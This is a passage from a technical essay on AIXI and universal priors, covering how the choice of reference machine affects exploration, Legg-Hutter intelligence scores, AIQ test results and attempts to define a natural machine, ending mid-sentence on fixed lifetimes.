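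Leike and Hutter prove the result for finite lifetimes. We can derive what remains of it under a discount that never reaches zero from a lemma in the same paper. According to the lemma, if two policies take the same actions for the first k cycles, their values at the start differ by at most Γ_{k+1}/Γ_1. They expect the same rewards in those cycles, and the later ones, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, carry only that share of the weight. On the indifference machine, any two policies expect the same rewards for the first m cycles even if they act differently, because the actions have no influence on the percepts. The same reasoning therefore gives

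|V^π₁_ξ′ − V^π₂_ξ′| ≤ Γ_{m+1}/Γ_1 for all policies π₁ and π₂.

For a geometric discount, the limit is γ^m.

| Key length m | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | about 10^(−46) | 0.00004 |

The harm depends on the key's length compared with how far the agent looks ahead. With a 100-bit key, the choice of policy hardly matters at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 more than a third of the total weight depends on it.

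U receives the first m actions only in scrambled form, so they do not affect later percepts either. All choices for these actions therefore have exactly the same value under any discount, and the agent may choose among them arbitrarily. From cycle m + 1, its actions work normally, and it acts on what it has learned from the percepts so far.

### What still holds on every machine

AIXI continues to learn the value of what it actually does. Let μ be the true environment and π any policy. If π generates the history, then with probability one

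V^π_ξ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Leike proves this on-policy convergence for every environment in the class and every prior that gives all of them positive weight, including the dogmatic prior. Convergence holds for the same reason as in prediction, because ξ gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. The agent at the left lever expects 0.2 and receives 0.2. Its only false belief is about the right lever, and the agent never observes anything that contradicts it.

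Sequence prediction is a stricter test because the agent's guesses don't affect the sequence. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise. AIXI isn't told that its guesses have no effect, and its class includes environments in which one forbidden guess leads to hell. Leike and Hutter consider a policy that gets every third bit right and the rest wrong. Its average reward of 1/3 is far enough above zero that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep following it. AIXI then does worse than an agent that guesses by tossing a coin.

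An agent with a horizon of one, which counts only the reward of the current cycle, escapes. Leike and Hutter explain that such an agent is too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it. It still counts the zero reward that disobeying would bring in the current cycle under ρ. But π guesses wrong in two cycles out of three, and the agent learns to expect almost no reward for obeying in those cycles. An agent with a long horizon obeys even then, for the sake of the correct guesses to come, but an agent with a horizon of one has almost nothing to lose, so sooner or later it departs from π. The departure earns a reward of 1, which eliminates ρ.

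Hutter gives an error bound of order 2^K for inductive tasks. The bound follows from a short argument when the horizon is one and the sequence is binary and computable.

1. The true environment has prior weight 2^(−K), and it has predicted everything so far. In it, the correct guess earns 1. So at least 2^(−K) of the original probability in ξ is on a reward of 1 for the correct guess.
2. If the agent guesses wrong, it does so because ξ puts at least as much probability on a reward of 1 for the wrong guess.
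3. The agent then receives 0, which eliminates that probability. Each error therefore removes at least 2^(−K) from the total.
4. The total starts at no more than 1, so there can be at most 2^K errors.

This limit is finite on every universal machine, but a change of machine can multiply it by 2^c, while the predictor's limit rises by only c. Step 2 fails with a longer horizon, because the agent may then choose a guess for the sake of later rewards, and a reward of 0 in this cycle need not eliminate anything.

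The other exception concerns environments without traps. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action, and in an ergodic one the agent can always get back to any state. Suppose the agent's class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, and its effective horizon (the number of cycles ahead that carry half of the remaining discount weight) grows without limit. Its value then converges to the optimal value, whatever positive prior weights it gives the environments in the class. Leike stresses that the agent must use a mixture over this restricted class, which AIXI does not do because its class includes hell. He also notes that if the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can lock the agent into a policy even in these environments, because the threatened punishment only has to last as long as the agent cares about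 the future.

### Whether it matters that the machines are contrived

Leike and Hutter designed both machines to produce bad behaviour, and they call both unnatural. It is plausible that an ordinary programming language would avoid this behaviour, but this isn't a theorem. Someone who picked such a language for unrelated reasons is unlikely to get one in which "copy the world, but punish every departure from π" is among the shortest programs. In an ordinary language, a small edit also turns a program that punishes departures from π into one that rewards them, so the two have similar lengths and similar weights. The expected punishments and rewards should then roughly cancel, though rough cancellation may not be enough to prevent the bad behaviour.

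The punishing environment can stop an agent from exploring without having an overwhelming weight. Suppose it has weight p, obeying π is worth v, and departing is worth u under the rest of the mixture. The agent obeys whenever v > (1 − p) · u, or equivalently p > 1 − v/u. If v = 0.5 and u = 0.6, any p above 1/6 is enough. Raising a hypothesis from a weight of 1 per cent to 1/6 multiplies its odds by about 20, which takes between four and five bits. Two reference machines could easily differ by that much even if neither was designed to prevent exploration. The dogmatic prior uses extreme weights so that the proof works even when departing is actually worth 1. When the two values are closer, a modest bias can decide whether the agent ever learns what departing is worth.

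Bad priors are known to lead to bad decisions in any Bayesian agent, but the universal prior was supposed to avoid this problem because its designer could pick any universal machine and let the data correct the bias. This works for a predictor, up to the compiler constant. But an agent may never receive the data that would correct its bias, so universality alone doesn't make a prior good enough to act on.

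An agent is sensible to refuse an experiment if it has good reason to think the experiment will probably destroy everything it values, and an agent that tries every action would eventually find a fatal one. But the dogmatic prior's high weight on hell comes from the choice of machine, with no evidence behind it. A rule of ignoring very improbable hypotheses doesn't help, because the punishing environment has a weight of 0.909. Such a rule is meant for cases in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss dominates a decision, whereas the rewards here lie between 0 and 1.

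A more promising remedy is a training phase in which an operator overrides the agent's choices. One forced pull of the right lever is enough to correct the dogmatic prior defined above, but the same construction also works with a delayed punishment. Suppose ρ copies ξ for the first T cycles whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from π only after that. The mixing lemma covers this environment too, and the only addition to its description is the number T. So for any length of training fixed in advance, there is a universal machine whose dogmatic prior the training does not correct. The operator also needs to know which forced actions are safe, and may not be able to tell this from the agent's history in an environment with traps.

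Universal agents can also fail without a contrived machine. Leike restates a theorem by Laurent Orseau that for every universal prior, however natural, there is a computable environment in which the agent eventually stops exploring and then permanently falls short of the best achievable value. A well-chosen machine may prevent an agent from keeping to an absurd policy from its first cycle, but it cannot make a purely Bayesian agent find the best policy in every computable environment.

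## How intelligence scores and optimality claims change with the machine

A universal mixture can also be used to grade agents. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition meant to apply to people, animals and machines. The Legg-Hutter score averages an agent's success over all computable environments under a universal prior, so it depends on the reference machine, as AIXI does.

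### The score and its top agent

For a policy π and a universal mixture ξ, the score is

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V^π_ν = V^π_ξ,

where every value is the one at the start, before the first percept. The score is simply the policy's value in the universal mixture. The 2007 definition caps the total reward of each environment instead of discounting, while *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* uses discounted values, which keep the score between 0 and 1. No policy reaches either end, because the class contains one environment that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0.

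By definition, AIXI is the policy that maximises V^π_ξ, so it has the highest possible score whenever the score and the agent use the same mixture. This requires no result about how well AIXI learns. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward r by 1 − r turns a minimiser into a maximiser.

In the toy example with environments L and R, machine A favours L by 16 to 1 and machine B favours R by the same odds. The scores below use the discount 0.9^t and weights that add up to one.

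| Agent | What the first action decides | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI built on A | One reward | 0.994 | 0.906 |
| AIXI built on B | One reward | 0.906 | 0.994 |
| AIXI built on A | All rewards | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| AIXI built on B | All rewards | 0.059 | 0.941 |

Each agent ranks first on its own reference machine. If a wrong first action loses one reward, changing the machine lowers the agent's score by about 0.09. If the first action determines all later rewards, changing the machine lowers the score from near the top to near the bottom.

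### Agent and score on different machines

The same reversal can be almost total in the full class of environments. Leike and Hutter prove three results about it.

Some AIXIs score almost as low as any agent can. For every universal mixture ξ and every ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ such that the AIXI built on ξ′ scores within ε of the minimum under ξ. The proof uses a table of the actions that a lowest-scoring policy takes in the first k cycles. A policy that follows the table and then repeats one arbitrary action is computable, and for large enough k it scores within ε/2 of the minimum because later cycles carry little discount weight. Let ξ′ be a dogmatic prior that assigns high probability to hell after any departure from this computable policy. AIXI's value is then within ε/2 of the policy's value in every environment. Since ξ is an environment in the class, AIXI's score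 under ξ is within ε of the minimum.

We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. For any AIXI and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture on which that AIXI scores at most ε, although the best possible score is at least 1 − ε. Let a be AIXI's first action, and let ν be an environment in which a leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. By the mixing lemma, (1 − ε) · ν + ε · ξ is a universal mixture for any rational ε. AIXI gets no reward from ν and at most ε from the rest. Any policy with a different first action gets at least 1 − ε from ν.

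Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores within ε of the best if the score is measured with the dogmatic prior ξ′ built for that policy. The AIXI built on ξ′ has the top score by definition, and its value differs from the policy's by less than ε in every environment, including ξ′. The idle agent comes close to the top only because policies that used to do better now probably end up in hell. Its own score is the same under ξ′ as under ξ if the weights are scaled to add up to one, because the punishing environment gives an obedient agent exactly the rewards that ξ gives.

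A cruder method does raise the policy's own score. It gives a weight of 1 − ε to an environment in which the policy's first action leads to heaven and any other first action leads to hell. The policy then scores at least 1 − ε, whether or not it is computable, but so does every other policy with the same first action.

This can happen even when the new machine is close to the original. With ε = 0.001, the new machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the old machine's programs, yet AIXI can score at most 0.001 on a measure whose best score is at least 0.999.

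The range of possible scores can also have a large gap. Leike and Hutter use a reference machine that gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which one first action leads to heaven and the other to hell, and 0.001 to an ordinary mixture. A policy that chooses heaven scores above 0.999 and one that chooses hell scores below 0.001, so the score depends almost entirely on the first action. No deterministic policy scores in between, though an agent that tossed a coin for its first action would score about 0.5.

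### Pareto optimality

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. The definition involves no weights, so it doesn't depend on the reference machine.

In a small class, Pareto optimality can exclude bad policies. Suppose the class contains only L and R, and a policy tries left once, learns which environment it is in, and then always picks the action with reward 0. Picking the rewarded action instead would raise its value in both environments, so the policy is not Pareto optimal.

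In the class of all computable environments, however, every policy is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction:

1. Suppose π is not Pareto optimal. Then some rival policy does at least as well as π in every environment and strictly better in at least one.
2. The two policies must therefore choose different actions after some history h that both can reach, at a cycle k from which rewards still count (Γ_k > 0).
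3. Define an environment μ that replays the percepts of h for the first k − 1 cycles. At cycle k, it checks the action. If the agent takes π's action, μ pays 1 forever, and otherwise it pays 0 forever.
4. Both policies collect the same rewards before cycle k. From then on π gets everything and the rival nothing, so π's value in μ is higher by Γ_k/Γ_1.
5. The rival therefore does worse than π in μ, which contradicts step 1.

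The environment μ is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action. The advantage in step 4 may be tiny if the policies first differ late, but any positive difference is enough, because Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the size of gains and losses. Since μ has finitely many states, the proof also works for classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments.

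Pareto optimality is therefore trivial in this class, because even the worst policy has it. Having the highest Legg-Hutter score, also called balanced Pareto optimality, is nontrivial but depends on the reference machine. Being optimal in the true environment would be nontrivial and independent of the machine, but choosing such a policy requires knowing the environment in advance. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and objective, and that it is a relative theory of intelligence. Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on the machine, but AIXI lacks it.

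### Hibbard's criticism

Bill Hibbard had raised the problem with the score several years earlier, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008). He reported that Legg and Hutter thought one could simply pick a universal machine, because changing the machine changes complexities only by a constant, though they cautioned that the choice could affect how agents compare. Hibbard argued that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted. A journal version, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, followed in a volume dated 2009.

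Hibbard's first proposition is that a single environment can determine almost the whole score. For any environment μ and number n, he defines a machine on which the program "1" computes μ. A program that starts with between one and n zeros followed by a 1 never halts, and a program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs whatever follows on an ordinary machine. The weight of μ is 1/2, and all other environments together weigh less than 2^(−n). If n = 10, an agent's score is half its value in μ, plus less than 0.001. He also noted that one could choose μ to give AIXI a reward of 0 in each of the first n cycles and some other agent a reward of 1, so that the other agent scores higher. Leike and Hutter made this precise in their fixed-AIXI result, which uses only the first action.

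Hibbard's other proposition resembles the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite problems. He considers finite-state environments that never return to an earlier state, and gives equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. Every agent then scores the average of the possible rewards. If two environments differ only in the reward for one action in one state, an agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that state, which it does at most once. Every reward is therefore equally likely, whatever the agent has learned.

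Hibbard could not extend this result to Legg and Hutter's score, which counts each distinct environment once, however many programs produce it. He said that a similar result would hold for some universal machine if the score summed over programs. The indifference prior does sum over programs, and under it all policies likewise get the same score when the agent's lifetime is finite.

He also objected to giving short programs more weight. That weighting suits programs that serve as explanations, since simpler explanations are preferable, but the programs in an intelligence test are the tasks, and longer ones tend to be harder. He proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and setting minimum and maximum program lengths, so that the test would resemble the physical world and no single environment could dominate. This excludes the machine in his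 proof, but someone still has to choose the language and the limits.

### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, answered Hibbard with an experiment. They accepted that problematic machines exist and called the measure's dependence on the machine perhaps its most worrying potential problem. But they expected a fairly simple and natural machine to give sensible results.

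They also claimed that AIXI would score well on any machine if agents could train on sample environments before the test. This claim is too strong for any fixed amount of training. A measure can put nearly all its weight on an environment that gives reward only after the agent enters a long password. If there are more possible passwords than training attempts, AIXI never tries at least one of them, and a patient agent that happened to know that password would score far higher.

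The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test estimates an agent's intelligence score by sampling. It draws random programs, runs the agent once in the environment each program defines, and averages the rewards. Shorter programs come up more often, so the test does not have to calculate Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can do in general.

The reference machine runs BF, a programming language whose eight one-symbol instructions move along a tape, change its cells, read, write and loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions, then writes a reward followed by an observation. The test rescales the reward to between −100 and 100 and discards programs that exceed 1,000 computation steps in a cycle. Episodes have a fixed length, and the test does not discount rewards, because a geometric discount would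 give the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has learned the most.

The first bit of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random scores zero. This rule also cancels the effect of the simplest rigged measure, because every first action has the same expected score if a heaven-or-hell environment and its reversed copy are equally likely.

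Legg and Veness tested six agents, with 10,000 sampled programs per test for all but the most expensive one:

- Random picks actions at random.
- Freq usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations.
- Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
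- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that plans by simulating possible futures.

With episodes of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in the order of that list, from Random to MC-AIXI, as the researchers had expected. With shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower. MC-AIXI, which was slow to learn, no longer ranked first, while the others kept their order. The length of an episode is the agent's lifetime, so the ranking depended on the lifetime even on a fixed machine.

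Legg and Veness then changed details of the machine, such as the number of tape symbols (2, 10 or 20 instead of 5) and the order of reward and observation, and reported qualitatively similar results. They had some hope that BF wasn't a special case because it was the first and only reference machine they tried, but they counted it as just one data point.

A high AIQ also depends substantially on doing well in environments with very short BF programs, because almost 40 per cent of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found that programs of fewer than five symbols produced uninteresting environments, while they could not understand many of those with about 30.

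### Replications with other settings

Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments with newly sampled programs. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) reports the difference between each agent's best score and the original score on the default machine with five symbols.

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
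| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The differences from the original test are small, and the ranking is the same. MC-AIXI differs most, but Vadinský did not know which parameters the original test had used for it.

His results changed when he varied the number of symbols, which also sets the number of available actions. Average scores on the 20-symbol machine differed significantly from those on the machines with 2, 5 and 10 symbols, and the ranking of the agents changed. Every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of actions grew, and MC-AIXI's score fell the most. Vadinský suggests that the agents' parameters may have been tuned too closely to the five-symbol machine. Giving the agents more observation cells made no significant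 difference to the average scores.

This change is much milder than any in the proofs, because all four machines run the same language and nobody designed them to favour a particular agent. The ranking was still not stable. The published replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), describes the test as apparently reliable, but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings.

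Vadinský also ran MC-AIXI with 840 parameter combinations. With 100,000 cycles per episode, the most influential parameter was how many cycles ahead the agent planned. Agents that planned one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, and those that planned two to five cycles ahead averaged 49.5. The test counted 100,000 rewards in both cases, so the gap comes from the agent's planning rather than a change in the measure.

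Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, used the test to compare two deep reinforcement learning methods with Q-learning, again on the five-symbol BF machine. The best scores were similar after enough training but differed widely after short training. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested another deep reinforcement learning method. Testing more agents on BF can't show whether a different language would rank them in the same order.

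### The score in recent work on superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, still uses the score to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, but describes this use as "not literal". Its working definitions compare systems with individual people and with large groups of experts, so they don't depend on a universal machine.

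They state AIXI's optimality in relative form, as the highest expected reward under the universal prior. They also claim that AIXI must eventually outperform more specialised algorithms as the test tasks broaden towards the full set covered by the score, provided it has received the same training data. This holds if AIXI and the score use the same reference machine, but the fixed-AIXI result shows that it can fail if they don't. The idea of a continuum also requires a suitable machine, because deterministic policies can't get intermediate scores on the machine with the gap.

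Genewein and colleagues discuss the choice of reference machine as one of the theory's shortcomings. They note that researchers often consider it irrelevant in the limit because of the invariance theorem, but that it may cause problems in practice. The fixed-AIXI result shows that an agent's intelligence score can change with the machine despite the theorem.

They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Like Hibbard's programming language, this would fit the weights to the world the agent has to act in. The resulting prior would depend on which sources people considered interesting, and an agent trained on those sources could still score badly on a measure that gives more weight to other environments.

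## Attempts to single out a natural reference machine

If we had a principled reason to prefer one universal machine as the reference machine, the choice would no longer be arbitrary. That machine would determine AIXI's prior and the Legg-Hutter score, and we could reject the dogmatic and indifference machines because they are not that machine. AIXI would still stop exploring too early in some environments, since Orseau's theorem applies to every universal prior, but its failures would no longer vary with the choice of machine.

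In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) called formally identifying natural machines the most important open problem of universal induction, and probably the hardest. Among the 28 problems he ranked there, he placed it first for difficulty and second for importance. His modest goal was to list desirable properties and show that some machine has them all. His more ambitious goal was to find the single best machine, which he wrote a year later would make inductive inference "absolutely objective".

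### Machines that emulate one another at random

The most ambitious attempt is Markus Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). It starts from a machine like V, which has a random million-bit string built in. V can emulate the ordinary machine U with one extra bit, but U needs about a million bits to emulate V. Müller proposes that unnatural machines are hard to emulate in general, so a random process in which machines emulate one another should rarely reach an unnatural one.

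Fixing the first bit of a universal machine's input gives another machine, which reads its own input as the rest of the original machine's input. At least one of the two possible first bits gives a machine that is still universal. If both do, a coin flip decides between them, and if only one does, the process moves to that one. Repeating this step gives a random walk on the set of all universal machines.

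A stationary distribution is a set of weights μ that one more step of the walk leaves unchanged:

μ(U) = Σ_V μ(V) · P(V → U).

Suppose there were only two machines, A and B, and each step led from A to B with probability 1/2 and from B to A with probability 1/1024. The flows balance when μ(A)/2 = μ(B)/1024, so B has 512 times the weight of A. Machine A gets only about 0.2 per cent of the total weight because it is hard to reach.

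With such weights for all universal machines, we could average their priors instead of having to choose a reference machine. The probability of a string would be its average probability across the machines, weighted by μ, and its complexity would be minus the logarithm of that average.

### Why no stationary distribution exists

Müller proves that the full set of universal machines has no stationary distribution. His proof constructs a sequence of machines along which the walk can continue forever without returning.

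1. The machine M_1 reads its input in blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more bits. When it finds a block of zeros only, it passes the rest of the input to U. If the input runs out first, it prints a one for every completed block. M_1 is universal, because a single 0 turns it into U.
2. Let M_i be the machine that remains after i − 1 blocks that each contained a one. M_1 checks only whether a block is all zeros, so every other block of the same length has the same effect.
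3. From M_i, the next i coin flips are all zeros with probability 2^(−i), and the walk escapes to U. Otherwise it arrives at M_{i+1}.
4. The probability of never escaping is (1 − 1/2) · (1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/8) and so on, which comes to about 0.289.
5. A walk that reaches M_1 therefore has at least a 28 per cent chance of never returning to it. Every universal machine can reach every other, so the probability of being at any particular machine tends to zero. Weights that are all zero cannot add up to one.

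Müller compares M_1 to a computer virus because it mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself. His second proof points to a more general obstacle, which a better-designed random walk might not avoid.

### The renaming argument

Let σ be a computable rule that swaps two strings, say a million ones and a random string of the same length, and leaves all others unchanged. Applying σ to the output of every universal machine gives the same set of machines in a different order. The probabilities of moving between machines also stay the same, because σ changes only what the machines print.

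A stationary distribution would be unique, so it would have to give both strings the same probability. (A string's probability here is the chance that the walk is at a machine that prints it without further input.) The same argument works for any two strings, so all of them would be equally probable. That is impossible, because there are infinitely many strings and each would need a positive probability. A method that doesn't depend on how things are named therefore cannot give simple strings a higher probability than random ones, which is the preference it was meant to make precise.

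Müller gives the swap a physical meaning. To measure the complexity of the state of a box of gas, we first have to write the state as a string. We could list the positions before or after the velocities, and use various number formats. A computable rule translates each encoding into any other, but the complexity of the string depends on the encoding. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constants will face this ambiguity and must therefore fail.

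The same ambiguity affects agents. In the toy example with environments L and R, exchanging the names "left" and "right" turns L into R and machine A into machine B. A rule that ignored names would have to give L and R equal weights, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either first action.

Müller argues for his general conclusion but does not prove it for every conceivable method. The argument is convincing for methods that use only information about which machines emulate which, since renaming preserves that pattern. A method could avoid the problem by using information about what the strings stand for, but somebody would have to supply it. Hutter called Müller's attempt "remarkable but failed" and thought progress would need a conceptual breakthrough.

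### Restricted sets and other averages

Stationary distributions do exist for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, we choose a short reset word u and a suitable universal machine U, then alter every machine so that it behaves like U as soon as u appears in its input. From any machine, the next few coin flips spell out u with probability 2^(−length(u)), so the walk keeps returning to the altered version of U.

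The resulting weights do not depend on where the walk starts. They also remove some biases of individual machines. For example, if every machine in the set has a counterpart there that prints the same output with all bits inverted, then 10111 and 01000 have the same probability.

But the designer still has to choose the set of machines. The designer also chooses U, and with a two-bit reset word, the altered version of U receives at least a quarter of the total weight. Müller also proves that if a set has a stationary distribution, so does the set obtained by renaming all its outputs, so no set of this kind can be the only natural one.

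We could also drop the random walk and average the machines with weights of our own. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies such averages as a model of learning from a dataset, and proves that they give exactly the same class of priors as single universal machines do. An average of universal mixtures gives every environment a positive weight, so it is a universal mixture. Conversely, let ξ be any universal mixture and c any average of universal mixtures. Since c is itself in the class, we can take a little of its weight out of ξ and write

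ξ = (1 − δ) · ξ′ + δ · c,

where ξ′ is another universal mixture and δ is small. This makes ξ an average of universal mixtures too. Young works with sequences, but the algebra is the same for environments with actions. Even the dogmatic prior is therefore an average over all universal machines, for some choice of weights, and averaging doesn't exclude any prior.

### Short compilers to and from a trusted machine

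A less ambitious approach starts with a reference machine that people already agree on. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests calling a candidate machine natural if the agreed machine has a short interpreter for it. Leike and Hutter also require the candidate to have a short interpreter for the agreed machine.

The two demands prevent different biases. If the trusted machine needs at most c bits to run the candidate's programs, the candidate can't give any environment more than 2^c times the weight that the trusted machine gives it. This excludes V, which inflates the weight of one random string. If the candidate needs at most c bits to run the trusted machine's programs, it can't reduce any environment's weight by more than a factor of 2^c relative to the trusted machine. With c = 100, this excludes an indifference machine with a key of 1,000 bits.

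The dogmatic machine meets the second demand with only 4 bits for ε = 0.1. A limit low enough to exclude it would probably also exclude most ordinary programming languages. The first demand excludes dogmas that take many bits to describe, but not simple ones like "always pull the left lever".

The test also can't be used to tell which of two machines is biased. If the compilers between them are short in both directions, each machine passes when the other is the trusted one. Someone who trusted a dogmatic machine would find that it passed perfectly and an ordinary language was about as natural. Leike and Hutter accept that the test "just pushes the choice" to the trusted machine.

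Hutter's modest goal of listing desirable properties avoids naming a trusted machine, but a property may exclude less than it seems to. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) examine a natural candidate for such a property in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* Kolmogorov required only that a machine's complexities be minimal up to a constant. Solomonoff also required that the machine be able to imitate any other after reading a fixed prefix. Solomonoff's requirement excludes some machines, but the paper shows that it excludes no complexity functions.

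For the simplest version of Kolmogorov complexity, the proof relies on programs that start with many zeros being compressible. For a large enough d, no shortest program starts with d zeros, so we can install a universal machine behind a prefix of d zeros without changing the complexity of any string. The paper also proves this for the version used in the universal prior, where no program is the beginning of another.

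### Very small languages

One proposal is to choose the smallest language that can express everything, since a tiny language leaves little room for hidden information. Bauwens and colleagues review such proposals. In 1965, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily, but he expected reasonable machines to give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He thought this was precise enough for measuring the complexity of *War and Peace*.

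Leonid Levin, who helped develop the theory, wanted more precision. He pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, where a constant must be no more than tens of bits to be practical. The universal prior is one example, since its weights are 2^(−K). Levin designed a specific machine and thought that one version of it might reduce the constant to several tens of bits. Gregory Chaitin proposed a version of the programming language LISP as a reference machine.

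John Tromp used combinatory logic, in which programs consist of a few basic operations applied to one another. His universal program takes only 425 bits. This made it possible to replace some of the theory's unspecified constants with numbers. For example, a shortest program for x can be combined with a shortest program that computes y from that program. The resulting program outputs both x and y, and is at most 1,876 bits longer than the two programs together.

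Bauwens and colleagues are less optimistic about ordinary languages. They recall that an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit in several kilobytes on early home computers and suggest constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

| Estimate | Size | Corresponding factor in a prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's hope for his best version | several tens of bits (say 50) | about 10^15 |
| Kolmogorov's guess for reasonable machines | hundreds of bits (say 300) | about 10^90 |
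| Tromp's universal program | 425 bits | about 10^128 |
| Interpreters for ordinary languages | 10,000 to 100,000 bits | about 10^3,010 to 10^30,103 |

A predictor with a long sequence ahead of it may tolerate a few hundred extra errors, but even Levin's estimate is too large for an agent, because four or five bits can decide whether the agent ever tries the better action. He wrote that he would ideally want the arbitrariness to be only a few bits, but that this would require a very explicit idea of what "natural" means.

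A machine specified in 425 bits is too small to contain a random string of a million bits, but it could still contain a simple dogma. Its size also depends on the language used to describe it. There is no evidence that the environments with the shortest programs in combinatory logic are the ones an agent should prepare for. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody else seems to have made essential use of Levin's or Chaitin's machine.

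### The choice as an assumption or a convention

If no machine is neutral, we can treat the choice of machine as a statement of the designer's assumptions about the world. The book chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) takes this position on priors in general, holding that there is no "universal" prior because a prior expresses inductive assumptions, which nobody can justify in an absolute sense. It compares this with the lesson from machine learning that no learning method is best for every problem, citing Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021).

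Enough data will correct these assumptions for a predictor, but not always for an agent. Leike and Hutter credit Sunehag and Hutter (2014) with anticipating that a bad choice of machine could have drastic consequences, and cite that paper when calling AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. On this view, "AIXI is optimal" is incomplete unless it specifies a reference machine, just as "the train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour" is incomplete without a point of reference.

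People could still agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would settle on because it stands out. Each person could keep their preferred language by putting an interpreter for it into an oracle, a string of background information that programs can consult. The agreed machine would keep the constants in the theory small, and the effect of each person's oracle would appear separately in the error bounds.

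This would make different people's results comparable and show where their assumptions enter, but it would not make the assumptions harmless. According to the proposal, a finite oracle can be built into the machine, and the result is ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine. An oracle that contained an interpreter for a dogmatic machine's programs could therefore bring the dogma back.

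Bauwens and colleagues mention large language models as another possible source of probabilities. These models learn from a huge amount of data produced by people and nature, so they would add background knowledge that a bare machine lacks. But people would have to agree on which model and training data to use, and the suggestion is openly speculative.

Müller now works with the dependence instead of trying to remove it. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a theory in which algorithmic probability determines what an observer will experience next. A statement counts as one of the theory's statistical claims only if it holds for every universal machine, provided the machine stays the same as the data grow. If we applied this rule to AIXI, we would keep the theorem that the agent learns the value of its own policy. We would discard almost every claim about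 which action the agent takes, because for any computable policy, some universal machine makes AIXI imitate that policy as closely as we like.

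## What a fixed lifetime does to the agent's behaviour

Whatever its reference machine, AIXI needs a rule for how far ahead to count reward. The simplest rule is a fixed lifetime, m, after which reward no longer counts. Everitt, Leike and Hutter use such a lifetime in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2018).

### When the lifetime is known

A fixed lifetime is the right choice if the agent will run for m cycles and a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives. The agent then maximises what its designer wants, the expected total of r_1 to r_m.

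The agent also keeps to its plans. Suppose that in cycle k it found a better way to continue than its original plan. The rewards before cycle k are the same either way, so putting the better continuation into the original plan would have raised that plan's expected total. But the original plan already had the highest expected total, so no better continuation exists. The argument works because the agent always counts rewards up to the same last cycle.

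The effective horizon is half the number of cycles left, so it shrinks as the agent ages. With m = 1,000 it is 500 cycles at the start and 50 by cycle 901. This affects how much the agent explores. Suppose one lever pays 0.6 in every cycle, and a second lever pays 1 in every cycle with probability 0.1 and otherwise always pays nothing. With n cycles left, ignoring the second lever earns 0.6n. Trying it once and then keeping the better lever earns an expected

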